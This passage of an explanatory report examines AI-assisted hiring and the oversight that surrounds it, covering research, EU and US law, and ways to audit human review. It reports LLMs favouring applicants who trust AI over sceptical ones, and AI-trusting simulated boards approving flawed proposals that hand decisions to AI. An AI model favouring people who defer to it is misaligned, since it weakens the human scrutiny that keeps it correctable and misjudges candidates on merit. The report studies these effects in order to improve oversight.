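Screening could also gradually remove the people most likely to question a model's advice. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether models prefer applicants who trust AI. They took 566 real CVs and had GPT-4o write four versions of each opening summary, leaving the rest unchanged. One version expressed confidence in AI, one was sceptical, one mentioned using AI without taking a view, and one didn't mention AI. The sceptical version was polite and professional, and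 presented someone who knew AI well but insisted on checking its output and leaving decisions to people.

Seven models then chose between two versions of the same CV, seeing each pair in both orders. In a second test, they chose between different applicants for the same kind of job. The table gives signed preference scores, in per cent, against the sceptic:

| Model | Trusting version, same CV | Version without AI, same CV | Trusting version, different applicants |
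|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 54 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 58 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 6 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 62 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 21 | 4 |

The models penalised doubt about AI more consistently than they rewarded trust in it. Every model preferred both the trusting version and the neutral version, which never mentioned AI, to the sceptical one. But the trusting version's score against the neutral one ranged from −34 for Gemini 3 Flash to 37 for GPT-4o.

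The scores for identical CVs look alarming partly because the models had nothing else to choose by. When a model reported probabilities, the researchers also counted a difference of as little as 0.2 percentage points as a win, so a high score can reflect many slight preferences. When the models compared different applicants, qualifications mattered much more and the penalty mostly shrank to a few points.

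Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the preference may be legitimate, because familiarity with AI is useful in many jobs. But GPT-4o showed similar preferences when assessing chefs and fitness staff. For an aerospace engineer, a habit of checking automated output is arguably a qualification, and a model that lowers a candidate's score for it would be misjudging merit.

The second half of the study simulated company boards, with GPT-4o playing all five members of each board. The prompt gave all five the same attitude to AI. They read short business proposals along with an AI adviser's analysis, and decided by majority vote. About half the proposals contained a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations or figures that contradicted each other.

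| Attitude in the prompt | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral about AI | 100% | 77.0% |
| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The sceptical boards rejected most of the flawed proposals without rejecting more of the good ones. The trusting boards approved every flawed proposal to hand executive decisions to AI, and 72% of the other flawed proposals. Labelling a proposal as AI-written made no difference to the trusting boards, but the sceptical boards approved fewer flawed proposals with that label.

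The prompts may explain much of this result. The sceptics' prompt described AI as frequently unreliable and told them to advocate manual verification, so they would be expected to look harder for errors. A human director who distrusts chatbots may read a budget no more carefully than anyone else. The sample was also small, since the published rates imply only 37 different flawed proposals, each shown once as AI-written and once as human-written.

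The study didn't connect its two halves either, because the researchers chose the boards' attitudes instead of letting the screening models pick the members. Suppose GPT-4o filled each of five seats by choosing between a trusting applicant and a sceptical one. Its score of 6% for different applicants means it would pick the trusting one about 53% of the time. The chance of an entirely trusting board would rise only from 3.1% to 4.1%. Repeated selection over a career could make the shift larger, but nobody has measured that.

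Mao and colleagues propose a remedy called Merit-Attitude Factorization, in which the model scores skills, impact and professionalism separately, records the applicant's attitude to AI in its own field and leaves that field out of the total. With GPT-4o, this cut the trusting version's advantage over the version without AI from 81 to 14, and its advantage over the sceptical version from 81 to 54. But the sceptical version's disadvantage against the version without AI rose from 13 to 63. Telling the model to ignore attitudes to AI raised that disadvantage to 82. A panel that separates merit from attitude in its own prompt therefore has to test every comparison it cares about, because improving one can worsen another.

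### Whether managers lose their judgement

Even if groups keep their sceptics, people who consult a model for years may get worse at deciding without it. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a theoretical article by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues. They argue that managers learn practical wisdom from experience, reflection and dealing with people, and gradually lose it if they use AI as a shortcut, especially under time pressure. They call this loss "epistemic de-skilling".

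Lindebaum and colleagues expect AI to strengthen judgement in workplaces where managers have to justify their decisions to others. A manager in that position can't simply repeat a poorly explained answer from the model, so she has to work out the missing reasons herself. If they are right, a head of department who asks the panel to defend its choice does some good even when she approves it.

The article contains no measurements. Both effects could happen in the same office, and an employer can look for them in its log. If members' first scores predicted interview results well in the first year and poorly in the third, their unaided judgement may have declined, although a change of members or applicants could produce the same pattern. Having members score the same few past applications each year would be a better test, provided they don't remember them.

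### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

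A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, rejecting the credit agency SCHUFA's view that only the lender makes a decision. By analogy, an employer could have trouble arguing that people decided about 114 applicants if a model left them out and nobody read their applications.

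The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those intended for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables reviewers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
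- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Most of these duties concern what a reviewer is able to do. A head of department could meet them all and still approve every biased shortlist. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, so it wouldn't require a second reviewer for a hiring decision.

Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to tell workers and applicants about it. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for checking outcomes, because a new engineer's first annual review comes later. Under the GDPR, an employer that keeps records for longer needs a lawful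 reason and a deletion date.

None of these high-risk duties applies to hiring systems yet. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring and the other uses listed in the act's Annex III. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had appeared, on providers' quality management. Employers therefore have no official standard for adequate human oversight.

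An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants should check who counts as the provider. If the employer changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, it can take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that human oversight under the act only partly translates into fairness. Among the gaps they identify are the way the act divides oversight between providers and users, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange it. In the hiring panel, this division means that a vendor can warn about automation bias in its manual, but the employer decides whether the head of department has an afternoon or five minutes to review the AI's advice.

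IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. It calls for a named reviewer, limits on that person's authority, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happened. These are sensible, but they prove only that a review took place.

Checking for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data that EU law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties, extended an exception previously available to providers of high-risk systems to organisations that use AI. Under the new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an employer may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. It must restrict access to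 the data and delete them afterwards. The article permits these checks but doesn't require them. Employers don't need the exception to compare men with women, because sex and age aren't in the restricted categories.

### American rules and lawsuits

The United States has no federal law requiring audits of hiring AI. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, including to practices that harm a group unintentionally. An April 2025 executive order made cases of unintentional discrimination a low priority for federal agencies, but applicants can still sue.

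The best-known audit rule is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. It requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The employer must publish selection rates and ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it risks a discrimination claim.

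The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. A panel that treats the model's ranking as one consideration among several may therefore fall outside the law, even if the ranking sways every member. The audit examines the tool's selections or scores, so it wouldn't detect bias that the panel adds. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported at least 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the city had found only one in total.

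Illinois and California focus on discrimination rather than requiring a yearly audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and other employment decisions, and has required them to disclose when they use AI in those decisions. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant to a claim. A decision log could therefore be evidence for or against the employer.

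The most closely watched lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that he says used its screening tools. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as those employers' agent. If that claim succeeds, a vendor could be liable as well as its customers. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

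In August 2025 Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM, alleging that its screening software disadvantaged Black applicants by relying on details such as education and postcode. In January 2026 applicants sued Eightfold AI, arguing that its scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, which people have a right to see and dispute. These cases concern specialised screening software, and a court might take a different view of a chatbot that a panel consults informally, especially if nobody kept its answers.

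### When a review only looks fair

Applicants and employees may be satisfied with a review that corrects nothing. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or a person reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice of a seminar on the research, the experimenters also randomly varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

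People considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a person. Adding even minimal human review eliminated the gap overall, closing it fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

The experiments show that approval is poor evidence of a good review, since people hardly distinguished a careful check from a quick one. They measured how fair a procedure seemed, so they don't show that brief reviews fail to correct mistakes. Courts differ from hiring panels, and a rejected applicant may be harder to satisfy than a participant reading about someone else's case. Even so, an employer that surveys its applicants should not use the results to decide how long the head of department needs for a review.

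### What would show that review works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily check whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer was trained and has an override button, but neither fact shows that her decisions are better than the AI system's.

The most direct evidence of whether review improves decisions comes from comparing the same decisions before and after review, against a reference standard chosen in advance. For example, experienced engineers could judge whether each applicant met the criteria, without knowing what the model, the panel or the head decided. If the head's review corrects 7.5% of decisions and changes another 2.5% from right to wrong, the share of correct decisions rises by 5 percentage points. Detecting that gain with 80% probability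 takes about 310 cases. Detecting the same gain by comparing separate groups of reviewed and unreviewed cases would take about 900 cases in each group, if 80% of the unreviewed decisions were right.

The employer should also report the results separately for each group of applicants. The head should score the finalists before she learns the panel's choice, so that her agreement counts as a second opinion.

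Planted errors can show whether the head stays alert between audits. TechDispatch describes software that inserts fictional threats into airport X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. An employer could similarly add a past application with an altered score to the head's pile from time to time, then remove it before anyone makes a real appointment. The employer should tell her that it runs these tests without telling her when.

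None of these checks finds a strong engineer whom both the model and the panel passed over. The employer can estimate how often this happens by having an experienced engineer read a random sample of rejected applications. If none of ten applicants in the sample deserved an interview, up to 26% of all rejected applicants could still have deserved one, at 95% confidence. If none of 60 did, the limit falls to about 5%. Reading 60 applications takes ten hours at ten minutes each.
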